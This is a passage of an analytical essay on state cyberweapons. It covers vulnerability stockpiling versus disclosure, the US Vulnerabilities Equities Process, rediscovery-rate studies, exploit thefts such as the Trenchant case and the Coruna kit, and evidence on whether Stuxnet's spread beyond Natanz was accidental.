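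In Germany, the turbine maker Enercon lost remote monitoring and control of 5,800 wind turbines, according to NATO CCDCOE's *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*. Britain, the United States and the European Union blamed Russia for the attack, but Russia denies carrying out such operations. The likely aim was to disrupt Ukrainian military communications.

This case resembled that of the foreign ministry's mail server, but on a continental scale. The attackers hit the system they had chosen, and the harm reached others because civilians in several countries shared it, so giving up worms would not have protected the Germans. Customers in other parts of the same satellite's network, including governments, kept their service. The attackers might have been able to send the commands only to modems in Ukraine, but it is unclear from Viasat's account whether they could sort modems by country.

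### Whether governments hold back now

Some governments have at least published standards. The National Cyber Force, Britain's offensive cyber unit, promises in *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice* (2023) that its operations will be "accountable, precise and calibrated", with tools whose behaviour it can predict and control. It also prefers general-purpose "blocks of capability" to tools built for a single job, because it often has no time to start from scratch. General-purpose tools can still be precise if the unit tailors the payload each time, but outsiders can't check whether it does, because it generally doesn't acknowledge its operations.

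Aitel has moved in a similar direction. He co-wrote *Responsible Cyber Offense* (Adams, Aitel and colleagues, 2021), which calls on states to conduct offensive operations responsibly and assumes that those operations will continue.

By 2026 the British principles were being questioned in Britain. In *New Thinking on UK Cyber Effects* (MacColl, De Angelis and colleagues, 2026), a collection funded by the National Cyber Force, Stefan Soesanto and Wiktoria Gajos warn that in cyber warfare "self-limitation invites exploitation". An official from the force suggests reconsidering some of the principles for the 2030s. Another chapter counters that Russia and China also face constraints, though theirs serve deniability and political pressure.

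International rules do little to restrain operators. Interface's *Assessing Irresponsibility in Cyber Operations* (2025), a guide from a European think tank, finds that frameworks such as the United Nations norms often lack the clarity, practical guidance or enforcement that operators would need. RUSI's *Licence to Operate*, a 2026 commentary from a British defence institute, reports that the United States has withdrawn from several cyber organisations and diplomatic forums, and that Germany is drafting a law that could allow more offensive operations in peacetime.

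Most of the irresponsible conduct that RUSI describes is deliberate. RUSI cites destructive attacks on Poland's energy sector, which have been attributed to Russian state hackers. It also cites Volt Typhoon, a campaign linked to China that broke into network equipment on a large scale, apparently to prepare for later sabotage. Being able to confine a weapon to its target does not stop its makers from choosing a power company as the target.

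## The case against keeping software flaws secret

Two days after WannaCry began to spread, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued that the trouble had started when the NSA kept a Windows vulnerability for its own use and then lost the exploit to thieves. In Microsoft's *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* (2017), he called on governments to report vulnerabilities to the software's maker rather than stockpile, sell or exploit them. He had first proposed this rule in February, as part of a "Digital Geneva Convention".

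If Smith is right, careful weapon design does not solve the problem, because a thief can take the exploit and leave out the configuration checks and expiry dates. Smith also did not think the NSA's loss was a one-off, since vulnerabilities stored by the CIA had appeared on WikiLeaks earlier that year.

His comparison with stolen Tomahawk missiles is imperfect. A stolen missile is missing from the warehouse and can be fired only once, whereas a stolen exploit is a copy that can be used on any number of computers or sold to several buyers while the original stays in place. However, an agency that loses an exploit can still warn the software's maker, which can issue a patch, while the army can't have the manufacturer make a stolen missile harmless.

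Smith had a stake in the argument because Microsoft had written the faulty software. He accepted that technology companies have the "first responsibility", but he did not excuse customers. In WGBH's *Microsoft President Urges Nuclear-Like Limits on Cyberweapons* (2017), he urged people to install patches. Some of WannaCry's victims were running Windows XP, then 16 years old.

### The case for keeping some

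Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator, defended the practice that November. According to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017), he described a tension between warning the public and keeping some vulnerabilities to use against highly capable opponents who might otherwise escape notice. Even Herr and Schneier, who criticize such secrecy, accept in *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities* (2017) that a modern intelligence service must keep access to some flaws.

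Defenders of secrecy also doubt that disclosure protects many people. If nobody else is likely to find a flaw, keeping it secret adds little risk. If software is full of flaws, an attacker who loses one can find another. And many customers don't install patches, including the one for the flaw that EternalBlue exploited.

The last point is the weakest, because a patch protects the customers who install it even if half ignore it, while secrecy leaves them all exposed. But disclosure depends on the maker fixing the flaw promptly, and Microsoft was slow to repair the print-service flaw that Stuxnet used.

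### How the United States decides

American agencies settle these questions through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which the government created in 2010 and kept secret until 2014. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* describes how it works:

1. An agency that discovers a zero-day sends a description to the secretariat and recommends disclosing it or keeping it.
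2. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies on the review board. They include the CIA, the NSA and the departments of Homeland Security, Energy and State.
3. Those agencies have five days to say how either choice would affect their offensive or defensive work.
4. If they can't agree, the board votes.
5. If the board chooses disclosure, the agency that found the flaw has seven business days to carry it out.
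6. If the board keeps the flaw secret, it reconsiders every year. If the government learns that criminals or foreign adversaries are using the flaw, the board has one business day to decide whether to disclose it.

The board can also warn only selected organisations, or limit how agencies use the flaw.

Agencies did not always follow these rules. Michael Daniel, who advised President Obama on cybersecurity, told Zero Day that between 2010 and 2013 only the NSA reviewed vulnerabilities, and it did so internally.

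A revised charter, published by the White House in November 2017, put the National Security Council in charge. It requires the board to put the public's interest first unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw, and it describes disclosure as in the national interest in the vast majority of cases. But agencies don't have to submit flaws they bought under a non-disclosure agreement, or flaws that a foreign government shared under a similar arrangement. A seller who wants to sell the same flaw to other customers has good reason to insist on such an agreement, so the exemption covers flaws that several buyers may already have.

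The charter is policy, not law, so a president can change it. Jason Healey of Columbia University told Zero Day he could easily imagine the Trump administration reversing the default, so that agencies keep a flaw secret unless they have a reason to disclose it.

The newest published figures appear to be for fiscal year 2023, in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. The government disclosed 39 vulnerabilities that year, of which 29 were new submissions and ten had come before the board in earlier years. The office could not say how many of the 39 the makers had patched, because the intelligence agencies do not collect that information.

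It also did not publish how many flaws the agencies kept. Officials have said in the past that they disclose more than 90 percent of what the board reviews. If that held for the 29 new flaws, the board kept about three that year, plus any exempt ones. That percentage is a poor measure of the danger, because a flaw as useful as the one behind EternalBlue would count as just one of the three.

### How often someone else finds the same flaw

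The argument that secrecy is safe depends on how often other people independently find the flaws that agencies keep secret. Nobody outside the agencies can observe that rate directly, so two studies from 2017 tried to estimate it from flaws outside the agencies' stockpiles.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND report, analyses more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016, using data from a private source code-named BUSBY. Ablon and Bogart checked which of the underlying vulnerabilities had since become public, and estimated that an exploit lasts 6.9 years on average after its discovery. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7 percent of the stock. The figure was below 1 percent over 90 days and 40 percent over all 14 years treated as a single period.

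*Taking Stock*, a Harvard study by Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), examined more than 2,600 vulnerabilities reported in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. It counted a flaw as rediscovered when two different parties reported it. The rediscovery rate was 12.7 percent overall and ranged from 10.8 percent for Chrome to 21.9 percent for Android.

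Those are the corrected figures. In the July version, 15 to 20 percent of flaws in Android, Chrome and Firefox were found by someone else within a year, according to The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought*. In October the researchers reported that some of the Chrome duplicates had come from Google's automatic testing system, or from one person reporting the same flaw repeatedly. Removing such errors and adding newly accessible records lowered the Chrome and Firefox rates by about three percentage points. The researchers also removed a thought experiment about intelligence agencies. The original abstract had suggested that rediscovery of flaws held by the US government might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year.

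Several differences between the studies help explain the gap:

- The Harvard flaws came from people who report what they find, often to the same few companies. Ablon and Bogart suggest that private exploit developers look for different flaws and use different methods. Automatic testing, for example, often turns up flaws that manual analysis does not.
- The Harvard team counted a second report to the maker. At RAND, a flaw counted only when it became public.
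- The 12.7 percent is a share of the whole Harvard sample, not an annual rate. A maker usually patches a reported flaw, which leaves little time for anyone to rediscover it, whereas a secret flaw can wait for years.

Critics of secrecy most fear that a hostile intelligence service will find the same flaw and also keep quiet, but neither study measured how often this happens. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* raised this objection to the RAND figures. The Harvard researchers did look at the Shadow Brokers leak, where outsiders had already found one of five serious vulnerabilities. They warned against relying on that 20 percent rate because nobody knows what share of the NSA's stock the five represent.

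### Five years of secrecy

Suppose the chance that someone else finds a flaw is the same every year, and call it p. The chance that nobody finds it for five years is (1 − p)⁵, so the chance that somebody does is

1 − (1 − p)⁵

If an agency keeps a flaw secret for five years, the chance that outsiders find it is 25 percent at RAND's rate of 5.7 percent a year. At 20 percent a year, the top of the range in the uncorrected Harvard paper, the chance is 67 percent. Even at RAND's rate, if the agency keeps ten flaws for five years and the discoveries are independent of one another, the chance that outsiders find at least one is 95 percent.

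The low estimate of 5.7 percent a year may also be too low for a newly found flaw. At that rate, a stockpile would lose a quarter of its flaws in about five years, but a quarter of the exploits in RAND's own data lasted no more than 18 months. Part of the difference may be that researchers sometimes publish flaws they found themselves, which ends a flaw's life without anyone rediscovering it. Ablon and Bogart also found that when outsiders find a flaw, they often find it within the first year. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, Brown, an exploit seller at Exodus, put the average life at about one year, though he was speaking from experience and gave no data.

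The EternalBlue exploit became public because someone stole it, and a low rate of rediscovery doesn't protect against theft. Rediscovery rates alone therefore can't settle whether the NSA should have kept the underlying flaw secret.

### What using a weapon gives away

An agency can also reveal a secret flaw by using it. Stuxnet spread on USB sticks by exploiting a flaw in how Windows displayed the icons of shortcut files. Opening an infected stick's folder was enough to run the worm. After analysts published how this worked, criminals copied the technique.

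The flaw also illustrates the risk that others will find a vulnerability that is being kept secret. According to Symantec's dossier, a criminal program from November 2008 exploited it seven months before the oldest Stuxnet version in the dossier's timeline, though nobody recognised this at the time. Stuxnet's makers may have wrongly believed that only they had the flaw.

One benefit of the exposure is that the maker learns about the flaw and can repair it. An agency that uses a zero-day widely risks arming criminals, but it also prompts the repair that Smith wanted, though only after the attack.

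### Thefts since 2017

A recent case shows how hard these tools are to guard. Trenchant, a division of the American defence contractor L3Harris, sells exploits only to the US government and its allies, and it stored its sensitive code on a network with no internet connection. Peter Williams, an Australian who became the division's general manager in 2024, copied code from that network to a portable drive and sold it to a Russian broker.

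Williams pleaded guilty in October 2025 to stealing eight exploit components over three years. A judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison in February 2026, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. Williams put his employer's loss at $35 million. His contracts were worth a total of more than $4 million, and he received at least $1.3 million.

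Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* adds details from the court papers. When Trenchant learned in October 2024 that a foreign broker had one of its components, it had Williams oversee the person running the internal inquiry, which concluded that nobody had broken into the secure network. Williams also discovered that a South Korean broker was using code he had sold to the Russians, and he then sold at least one more tool. The US Treasury identified the Russian buyer as Operation Zero and said the firm had resold some of the tools to at least one unauthorised user.

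Trenchant had already taken the most obvious precaution to protect its code, and the thief was a senior manager with legitimate access. This weakens any defense of secrecy that blames the theft on poor security at the company. Agencies that buy exploits also have to rely on the security of every contractor that makes them.

One week after the sentencing, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) described an iPhone exploit kit that had changed hands repeatedly. The kit's 23 exploits combine into five complete ways of taking over a phone when its owner visits a web page. Google's researchers first captured parts of the kit in February 2025, when a customer of a surveillance company was using it. That summer, a suspected Russian espionage group hid it on hacked Ukrainian websites. By the end of the year, criminals operating from China were using it on fake finance sites to steal cryptocurrency.

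The route between these users is well documented at each stop but not in between. Google said it was unclear how the kit had spread, though it suspected a market in second-hand exploits. The evidence on who built it comes from several places:

| Source | What it reported | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Google | The code has detailed comments in native English | Google named no maker |
| Kaspersky | Coruna updates a framework from Operation Triangulation, a 2023 iPhone spying campaign | Who ran that campaign |
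| iVerify, a phone security company | The United States built it, and someone leaked or stole it | The company has also claimed only "some evidence" |
| Two former L3Harris employees | Trenchant developed at least part of it | Both spoke anonymously |

Kaspersky (2026) compared the code of Coruna and Triangulation and concluded with confidence that the same author had written the kernel exploits, which attack the core of the phone's operating system, in both. This rules out the simplest alternative, that a stranger used published research to write the two Coruna exploits that rely on vulnerabilities Triangulation had exposed. Two of Coruna's other exploits date from after Triangulation's discovery, so someone had kept developing the framework. Russia blamed the NSA for Triangulation, whose targets included Kaspersky. The US government has neither confirmed nor denied the accusation (PC Gamer,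 *iOS exploit kit Coruna may have begun life as a set of*).

iVerify's *Coruna Exploit* (2026) states the American attribution most firmly. The former employees gave their account to TechCrunch, and Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026) passed on the suggestion that a Trenchant employee had sold the kit to Russia. The dates fit, since Williams was selling exploits from 2022 to 2025. But the court papers do not describe the tools he sold, and no public evidence places Coruna among them. Coruna is probably American in origin, and it is a reasonable guess that Williams sold it.

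Coruna also gives the defenders of secrecy some support. Apple fixed the flaw behind the kit's newest browser exploit in January 2024, over a year before Google first captured that exploit. The later victims had not updated their phones, and there were evidently enough of them to keep criminals interested. Roshan and Stein (2026), in *MoldyRoost*, traced an operation that spread exploits from Coruna and a second kit, DarkSword, through online advertisements. Between May and November 2026, they linked more than 480 advertising domains to it, with targets in over 47 countries.

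### When AI looks for flaws

Both rediscovery studies describe a period when people did the searching, helped by automatic testing tools. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Mythos Preview had found thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities. If defenders can search at that rate, rival intelligence services eventually can too, and a flaw will not stay secret for as long. If AI doubled RAND's annual rediscovery rate to 11.4 percent, the chance of rediscovery over five years would rise from 25 to 45 percent. The doubling is hypothetical, since nobody seems to have measured the real effect.

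The increase could be larger for the flaws that agencies value most. If Ablon and Bogart are right that exploit developers avoid rediscovery partly by searching in ways that others don't, a model that analyses code like a skilled person would reduce that advantage. It would also make secrecy less valuable to agencies, because they could replace a disclosed flaw more easily.

The argument that software has too many flaws for one disclosure to matter could also gain strength, at least for a while, because finding a flaw does not repair it. VulnCheck, which tracks vulnerabilities, contrasted Anthropic's thousands of findings with the 88 published security advisories that Anthropic later claimed. Some of the difference may be flaws that software makers are still repairing, since companies often delay publication until a patch is ready. An agency that reported its secret flaws would add them to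 the same queue for repair. Still, reporting them would give them some prospect of a patch, which they otherwise lack unless somebody else finds them.

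## Whether Stuxnet's spread was an accident

Each copy of the Stuxnet worm carried a list of the computers it had passed through, and the lists that analysts recovered begin at five Iranian organisations outside the Natanz enrichment plant. The makers apparently released it there so that somebody would carry it into the plant. This conflicts with the account of David Sanger's sources, who said that a programming error let the worm out of Natanz. The makers probably didn't expect it to reach about 100,000 computers. Still, they had written a program that copied itself onto machines they had no interest in, and they kept releasing it after it had started to spread widely.

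### How it got from one computer to the next

Symantec's dossier concentrates on the version of March 2010, which accounts for most of the known infections. That version could spread in several ways:

- On USB sticks, through the flaw in Windows shortcut icons that criminals later copied. The worm hid its files, so an infected stick looked normal.
- Through flaws in the Windows printing and file-sharing services. Microsoft had patched the file-sharing flaw in 2008, so this route worked only on computers without the patch.
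- Through shared folders. The worm tried the access rights of the infected computer's users on other machines in the network. Where they worked, it copied itself across and scheduled the copy to run two minutes later.
- Through the database of WinCC, Siemens's monitoring software, which had a password built into the program.
- Inside project files for Step 7, the Siemens software that engineers use to program controllers. Opening an infected project on another computer ran the worm there.

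Infected computers on the same network also compared version numbers, and the one with the newer version passed it to the other.

Stuxnet did not scan the internet as Slammer did, so it generally spread to another city only when someone carried it there or sent a colleague an infected project file.

### How it recognised the centrifuges

The spreading code and the payload had separate conditions. Almost any 32-bit Windows computer would do for the first, while the payload went through a series of checks:

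1. It replaced the file through which Step 7 communicates with controllers, so that it could read and change whatever passed between them.
2. Every 15 minutes it looked for a particular Siemens controller, the S7-315-2.
3. It checked that the controller used a certain communications module and at least 33 frequency converters, devices that set the speed of a motor. They had to come from Vacon in Finland or Fararo Paya in Tehran.
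4. If everything matched, it wrote its own code to the controller and monitored the motors. They had to be running at between 807 and 1,210 hertz.

The monitoring took nearly two weeks. The code counted speed readings, up to 60 a minute, starting at 1,187,136, and moved on when the count reached 2,299,104. At the full rate that takes

(2,299,104 − 1,187,136) / 60 ≈ 18,500 minutes, or just under 13 days.

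After another two hours the first attack began. The counter then restarted from zero, which made later waits about twice as long.

Ralph Langner, a German specialist in industrial control systems, converted the frequencies into rotor speeds. According to Langner's *To kill a centrifuge*, the first attack drove the rotors from their normal 63,000 revolutions a minute to 84,600. The later slowdown took them through critical speeds at which a rotor vibrates and may crack.

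Langner thinks Stuxnet's makers wanted to wear the centrifuges out, not destroy them all at once. Iran was running about 4,000 in the summer of 2010 and had another 5,000 in stock, so it could have replaced them after a single disaster. A slow series of unexplained failures would also make Iran's engineers doubt their own competence. That plan depended on nobody finding the worm, which gave the makers a reason to limit its spread.

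The payload's checks were incomplete. Later versions contained an unfinished attack on a larger controller, the S7-417. According to the steps Symantec lists, when an engineer updated one of these controllers, the worm wrote some of its code there without first checking for the Natanz configuration. The code never ran, but if the plant's own program had a data block numbered 8061, the worm could alter three bytes of it and upset the controller. Symantec raises this as a possibility and reports no case of it.

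### What held the worm back

Stuxnet's makers built in several limits on copying:

- A USB copy deleted itself after infecting three computers.
- An infected computer stopped copying the worm to USB sticks after 21 days.
- The worm would not install itself after 24 June 2012.
- It exited if it found the number 19790509 in a certain Windows setting. This may have served as a kill switch for computers that the makers wanted to protect.

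Liam O Murchu, who co-wrote the dossier, told Computerworld in 2010 that the three-computer counter showed the makers wanted the worm to stay close to where they released it. That is a fair reading of their intention, but the limit applied to each USB stick separately, and an infected computer could put the worm on new sticks for three weeks. The three weeks presumably started again on the next computer. The counter also did not affect the worm's movement across a local network.

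The expiry date also gave the worm a long time to spread, nearly 28 months from the March 2010 version. Some of the conditions that look like attempts to limit its spread were probably meant to avoid detection. For example, the worm exploited the file-sharing flaw only on computers whose antivirus data dated from before 2009, presumably because antivirus software with newer data might have detected it.

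The makers' server also let them track the worm and remove some copies. Infected computers that could reach the server reported their names, networks and addresses, and whether they had the Siemens software. The makers could send back any program, and the worm already contained a routine for removing itself. A lack of information or access therefore doesn't explain why the makers lost control of the worm on these computers.

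Symantec had seen no sign of the makers sending any program through this channel, but it began monitoring the traffic only on 20 July 2010 and could have missed any sent earlier. The server addresses were later redirected to keep the makers from controlling the infected machines, which ended any chance of recalling the worm that way.

### From one way of spreading to several

In *Stuxnet 0.5*, a 2013 Symantec report, McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues found that the oldest known version, 0.5, unlike later ones, could copy itself only into project files for Step 7, Siemens's engineering software. These files could be on the computer's own disk or on a USB stick. This version could not spread from a computer that lacked the software.

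| | Version 0.5 | June 2009 | March and April 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method of sabotage | Closing valves | Changing rotor speed | Changing rotor speed |
| Project files | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| USB sticks | Only inside project files | Windows Autorun | Shortcut flaw |
| Local network | Updates only | Two Windows flaws, shared folders, WinCC | Two Windows flaws, shared folders, WinCC |
| Stops infecting | 4 July 2009 | 24 June 2012 | 24 June 2012 |

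Version 0.5 also had the stricter target check. It read the labels engineers had given to valves and sensors and checked for names such as PV-A21-8-160, for a valve on centrifuge 160 in the eighth group of module A21. The module names and the arrangement of 164 centrifuges in 15 stages matched Natanz. If the labels matched the required format, the payload closed valves so that gas pressure would build up inside the centrifuges, while replaying 21 seconds of normal readings to the operators.

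Even this version spread beyond its target. Symantec's summary, *Stuxnet 0.5*, mentions a small number of dormant copies in project files around the world, years after the expiry date. The malware also crashed infected computers 20 days after installing itself, to force a restart.

The table is relevant to a theory that Roel Schouwenberg of Kaspersky gave Computerworld in 2010. He guessed that the 2009 version, which he thought spread only by USB stick, had missed its target, and that the makers then risked being noticed by releasing a more aggressive one. O Murchu agreed that this was possible but said the code gave no clear clues.

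Later analysis supports the view that the spread was a gamble, but suggests an earlier date for it. The 2009 version could already spread over networks, including through the flaw in the printing service, so the big change came in June 2009. The main addition to the spreading code in March 2010 was a better way to spread by USB stick. It replaced Autorun, which depends on Windows offering to open the stick in a certain way, with a shortcut flaw that only required someone to view the folder.

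In April 2010, the makers released a version almost identical to March's. One of the few differences was a later end date for USB copying. If they had been starting to worry about the spread, they would probably have moved that date earlier.

### What the officials told Sanger

According to Sanger's *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran*, the worm became public in the summer of 2010 because an error let it leave Natanz. emptywheel's blog post *StuxNet* reproduces a fuller passage, according to which an error in the code let the worm onto an engineer's computer while the computer was connected to the centrifuges. When the engineer took the computer out of the plant and connected it to the internet, the worm did not detect that it was somewhere else and started copying itself around the world.

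One of Obama's briefers suspected that the Israelis had modified the code, but didn't know whether Americans had taken part. Vice President Biden was more certain, saying "It's got to be the Israelis," according to Sanger's sources.

In a radio interview summarised by GBH (2012), Sanger said that he and his colleagues had at first assumed that intelligence officials released the worm on the internet in the hope of getting it into the Natanz plant. His sources convinced him that it had instead started inside the plant and "escaped like a zoo animal".

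The officials who blamed the spread on a partner had access to the operation that outside analysts lacked, but they also had reasons to prefer this version. Hudson Institute's *Leaking Cyberwar Secrets* argued that the White House wanted credit for the sabotage while the Israelis took the blame for its exposure. Blaming a partner also lets officials avoid explaining why the United States approved a worm that would infect other people's computers.

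### What the worm recorded

Each time Stuxnet infected a computer, it added the time, the computer's name and its network's name to a list that it carried to the next computer. A single file recovered in Indonesia could therefore show the route back to the first computer in Iran.

By February 2011, Symantec had 3,280 files. From them it reconstructed about 12,000 infections in 1,800 networks and traced them all to ten initial infections at five organisations, which it did not name. Kaspersky's *Stuxnet* (2014) named the five organisations, which Kaspersky had identified mainly from the network names after examining more than 2,000 files of its own.

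| Organisation | Work | First infections |
|---|---|---|
| Foolad Technic | Automation for steel and power plants | 23 June 2009, 26 April 2010 |
| Behpajooh | Industrial automation | 28 June 2009, 23 March 2010, 13 May 2010 |
| Neda Industrial Group | Control systems for power, oil and gas | 7 July 2009 |
| Control-Gostar Jahed | Control systems | 7 July 2009 (Kaspersky) or 19 July (Symantec) |
| Probably Kalaye Electric | Centrifuge development | 11 May 2010, on three computers |

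Kim Zetter, an American journalist, argued that Stuxnet's makers chose certain companies to carry the worm. *An Unprecedented Look at Stuxnet, the World's First Digital Weapon*, an excerpt from her book, describes the first four companies as contractors whose employees could unknowingly take it into Natanz.

Within weeks, on 22 July 2009, an engineer at Neda wrote on a Siemens forum that every PC at his company showed the same error in a Step 7 file. He said that flash drives passed the problem to other computers but DVDs did not. His antivirus software found nothing, and the discussion apparently ended without an answer.

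The March 2010 version caused 69 percent of the 12,000 known infections, or roughly 8,300, and Behpajooh is the only place where its makers are known to have released it. Kaspersky traced the branch that began there. On 24 April a copy moved from Behpajooh's network to another called MSCCO, which most likely belonged to Mobarakeh Steel, Iran's largest steel maker. Mobarakeh had many computers and did business with many other companies. Over the next two or three months the worm infected thousands of machines, and by July this branch had reached firms in Russia and Belarus.

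The other releases spread much less. In the lists Kaspersky had, the worm never left Neda or Control-Gostar Jahed. At Behpajooh, the releases of June 2009 and May 2010 hardly spread, although the May release used nearly the same code as the March one. Symantec thought the March copy might have started in a department with looser security, or that the recovered files might misrepresent how far each release spread. If the difference is real, the makers could have tested this code at the same company several times without learning how far it might spread.

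### How many computers it reached

By 29 September 2010, Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers. About 60 percent were in Iran, and the other 40,000 or so were elsewhere, with large numbers in Indonesia and India. Kaspersky gives a figure in the hundreds of thousands but doesn't explain it.

Symantec's count of infected computers is probably too low. It includes only computers that could contact the makers' server, so it misses those behind an air gap. New reports from Iran stopped on 22 August, most likely because Iran had blocked connections to the server rather than because the worm had stopped spreading there.

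The sabotage code did nothing on nearly all of these computers, but the worm could still be a nuisance. It was discovered because a customer in Iran asked the Belarusian company VirusBlokAda for help with computers that kept crashing and restarting.

### Testing the officials' story

The lists are strong evidence against a leak that began at Natanz. Grooten (2014), in *Stuxnet infected Natanz plant via carefully selected targets*, reports O Murchu's conclusion that every infection Symantec had traced started outside the plant. Sanger's own reporting partly supports this. According to The Telegraph (2012), one of the planners told him that they relied on people to bring the worm in on thumb drives, and that there was always somebody careless enough to do it. That required infected drives to be circulating outside Natanz first.

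Sanger's account of the internet's role also looks wrong. Connecting an infected laptop to the internet let the worm contact its server, but the worm couldn't search the internet for new computers to infect. In *Another Stuxnet Post*, Schneier quotes a critic who made this point against Sanger and added that the infections clustered among companies that worked together. The critic went too far in saying that Stuxnet had never been widespread, since it reached more than 155 countries through business contacts and USB sticks.

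Stuxnet could have leaked from Natanz even if its first infections were elsewhere. Suppose a technician from Behpajooh had carried the worm into the plant, and an engineer had later taken it home on a laptop. Every copy descended from that laptop would still have Behpajooh at the top of its list of infected computers, with the Natanz computers somewhere in the middle. Ruling this out requires checking the middle entries, but Kaspersky and Symantec have published only extracts. The best evidence against a route through Natanz is the link Kaspersky published from Behpajooh to the steel company.

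The 12,000 traced infections equal only about an eighth of the computers that Symantec counted. That matters less than it seems, because every file contains its whole history. If the 3,280 files were a random selection, and one copy in 1,000 descended from a leak at Natanz, the chance of finding at least one such copy would be

1 − 0.999³²⁸⁰ ≈ 96 percent.

The samples weren't collected at random, though. Security companies see files from networks where they have customers or contacts, and Symantec warned that it had very few samples of the 2009 version. A separate leak could be missing from the data if nobody examined the computers it reached. Version 0.5 kept no list of the computers it had infected, so an early escape of that version would also have left no record of its path.

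The officials said that, because of a programming error, the worm failed to detect that it had left the plant, which implies that it was designed to detect this. In Symantec's description, the spreading code checks the date, the version of Windows and the state of the USB stick, but not whether it is at Natanz. Such a check would have made little sense in a worm that started at a contractor's office and had to spread into the plant on its own. An early plan may have included one that a later modification removed, but the published code analysis doesn't show this.

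If a modification made the worm more infectious, it was most likely introduced in the June 2009 or March 2010 version. Langner believes that people with a stock of zero-days had joined the project by then, and he hints that they came from Maryland, where the NSA has its headquarters. This is hard to reconcile with Biden's remark about the Israelis, but Langner inferred it from the style of the code and had no direct evidence of who wrote which parts.

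### Did the makers accept the risk?

Symantec thought the attackers may have accepted infections elsewhere in order to reach the target. Kaspersky instead blamed "certain errors or design flaws" and concluded that the attackers had lost control of the worm. However, Kaspersky did not identify an error, and the route it traced can be explained without one. The worm entered a contractor's network, found a connection to a customer and copied itself, as it was supposed to do to reach Natanz.

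The two explanations are compatible, because Stuxnet's makers could have designed it to spread and still underestimated how far it would go. They needed the worm to move from contractors to a customer, but had no reliable way to direct it to a particular one. They may have expected it to infect a few hundred computers in Iran's automation industry, and overlooked how many other businesses a steel company deals with.

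The timing of the later releases suggests that Stuxnet's makers accepted at least some of its spread beyond Natanz. The worm reached the steel company on 24 April 2010. Five of the ten known first infections came after that date: one at Foolad Technic on 26 April, three at the suspected centrifuge developer on 11 May and one more at Behpajooh on 13 May. The makers could see reports from infected computers that had internet access, yet they kept releasing new copies. They may not have known the scale of the spread that early, since most of it came in the following weeks. Even so, they would probably have stopped if they had regarded any infection outside Natanz as a failure.

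Langner thinks somebody with access had to install the early version or hand over an infected project file. He suggests that the makers switched to self-copying versions because they had lost that access, or because other contractors they couldn't reach had installed the equipment that controls rotor speed. He adds that a worm could also find secret enrichment sites that the makers didn't know about.

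Reporting from the Netherlands fits the first explanation. In January 2024 the newspaper de Volkskrant named Erik van Sabben, a Dutch engineer recruited by his country's intelligence service, as the man who had brought the sabotage software into Natanz in 2007. He died in January 2009, five months before the makers released the first version with several ways to spread. The newspaper's account covers how the software entered Natanz but doesn't explain how it later spread or show that his death caused the redesign.

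Langner goes further and suggests that the makers had stopped worrying much about discovery, and that some may have seen a benefit in showing the world what such weapons could do. This is speculation, as he largely admits. The makers still hid the worm's files, signed its drivers with stolen certificates and fed the plant's operators misleading readings, so they had apparently accepted a higher risk of discovery without wanting it.

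Aitel complained that Zetter had almost no access to people in the secret world and partly reworked Sanger's material. That is a reasonable objection to her account of decisions in Washington, but it has less force against her account of the contractors, which draws on infection lists that don't depend on anyone's willingness to talk.

### The decision to continue

By July 2010 the makers knew that the worm was public, whether or not they had meant it to spread that spring. Sanger reports that Obama met Biden and the CIA director, Leon Panetta, in the White House Situation Room and asked, "Should we shut this thing down?" Advisers were not certain what Iran had learned about the worm, but they showed the president signs that it was still disrupting the plant. Obama decided to continue the operation.

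Obama also asked whether the worm could do damage elsewhere. In the book passage that emptywheel reproduces, he received hedged answers, but according to GBH's summary of Sanger's interview, officials assured him it could not. The difference matters because it affects whether Obama accepted an uncertain risk to outsiders or relied on experts who had ruled it out. The book is probably more reliable, since the radio summary is imprecise elsewhere too, placing the error at the end of 2010, months after the worm was discovered.

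Sanger's sources said that two newer versions then hit Natanz within weeks. Analysts have recovered neither. On 17 July 2010, however, the security company ESET found a Stuxnet driver signed with a second stolen certificate, and Symantec concluded that a fourth variant, later than the April version, probably existed. This variant may be one of the two that the officials described, or one that the makers had released before the meeting.

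The claimed benefit of continuing is more doubtful. The officials credited the last of these attacks with the loss of nearly 1,000 centrifuges, but Zetter's figures support the earlier of the two dates for that loss. The number of centrifuges enriching uranium fell from 4,920 in June 2009 to 3,936 in November, a difference of 984, or exactly six groups of 164. She cautions that some of the early losses may have been a lingering effect of the previous version. If the officials meant these centrifuges, the sabotage they cited in support of Obama's decision happened before he made it.

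### What would settle it

The complete infection lists would show whether Stuxnet spread from Natanz to the outside world. Someone would need to identify the Natanz computers in the lists, perhaps from their network names, and check whether any lie on a path of infections leading outside. If none do, the engineer's laptop played no part in the known spread. If one is near the start of a large branch of infections, Sanger's sources were right about how the worm got out, even if they were wrong about where it began.

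Records from the makers' servers could show when they learned of the spread and whether they tried to stop it. If the missing variant from the summer of 2010 had fewer ways to copy itself, that would suggest the makers regretted the earlier design.

Neither would establish what they expected beforehand. To learn that, historians need the planning papers of the American and Israeli agencies. The most useful document would be an estimate, written before June 2009, of how many computers outside Natanz the worm was likely to infect. A US House subcommittee held a hearing in July 2025 to mark 15 years since the worm's discovery, with Zetter among the witnesses, but it was about protecting critical infrastructure.

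## How much of the 2017 damage the stolen NSA exploit explains

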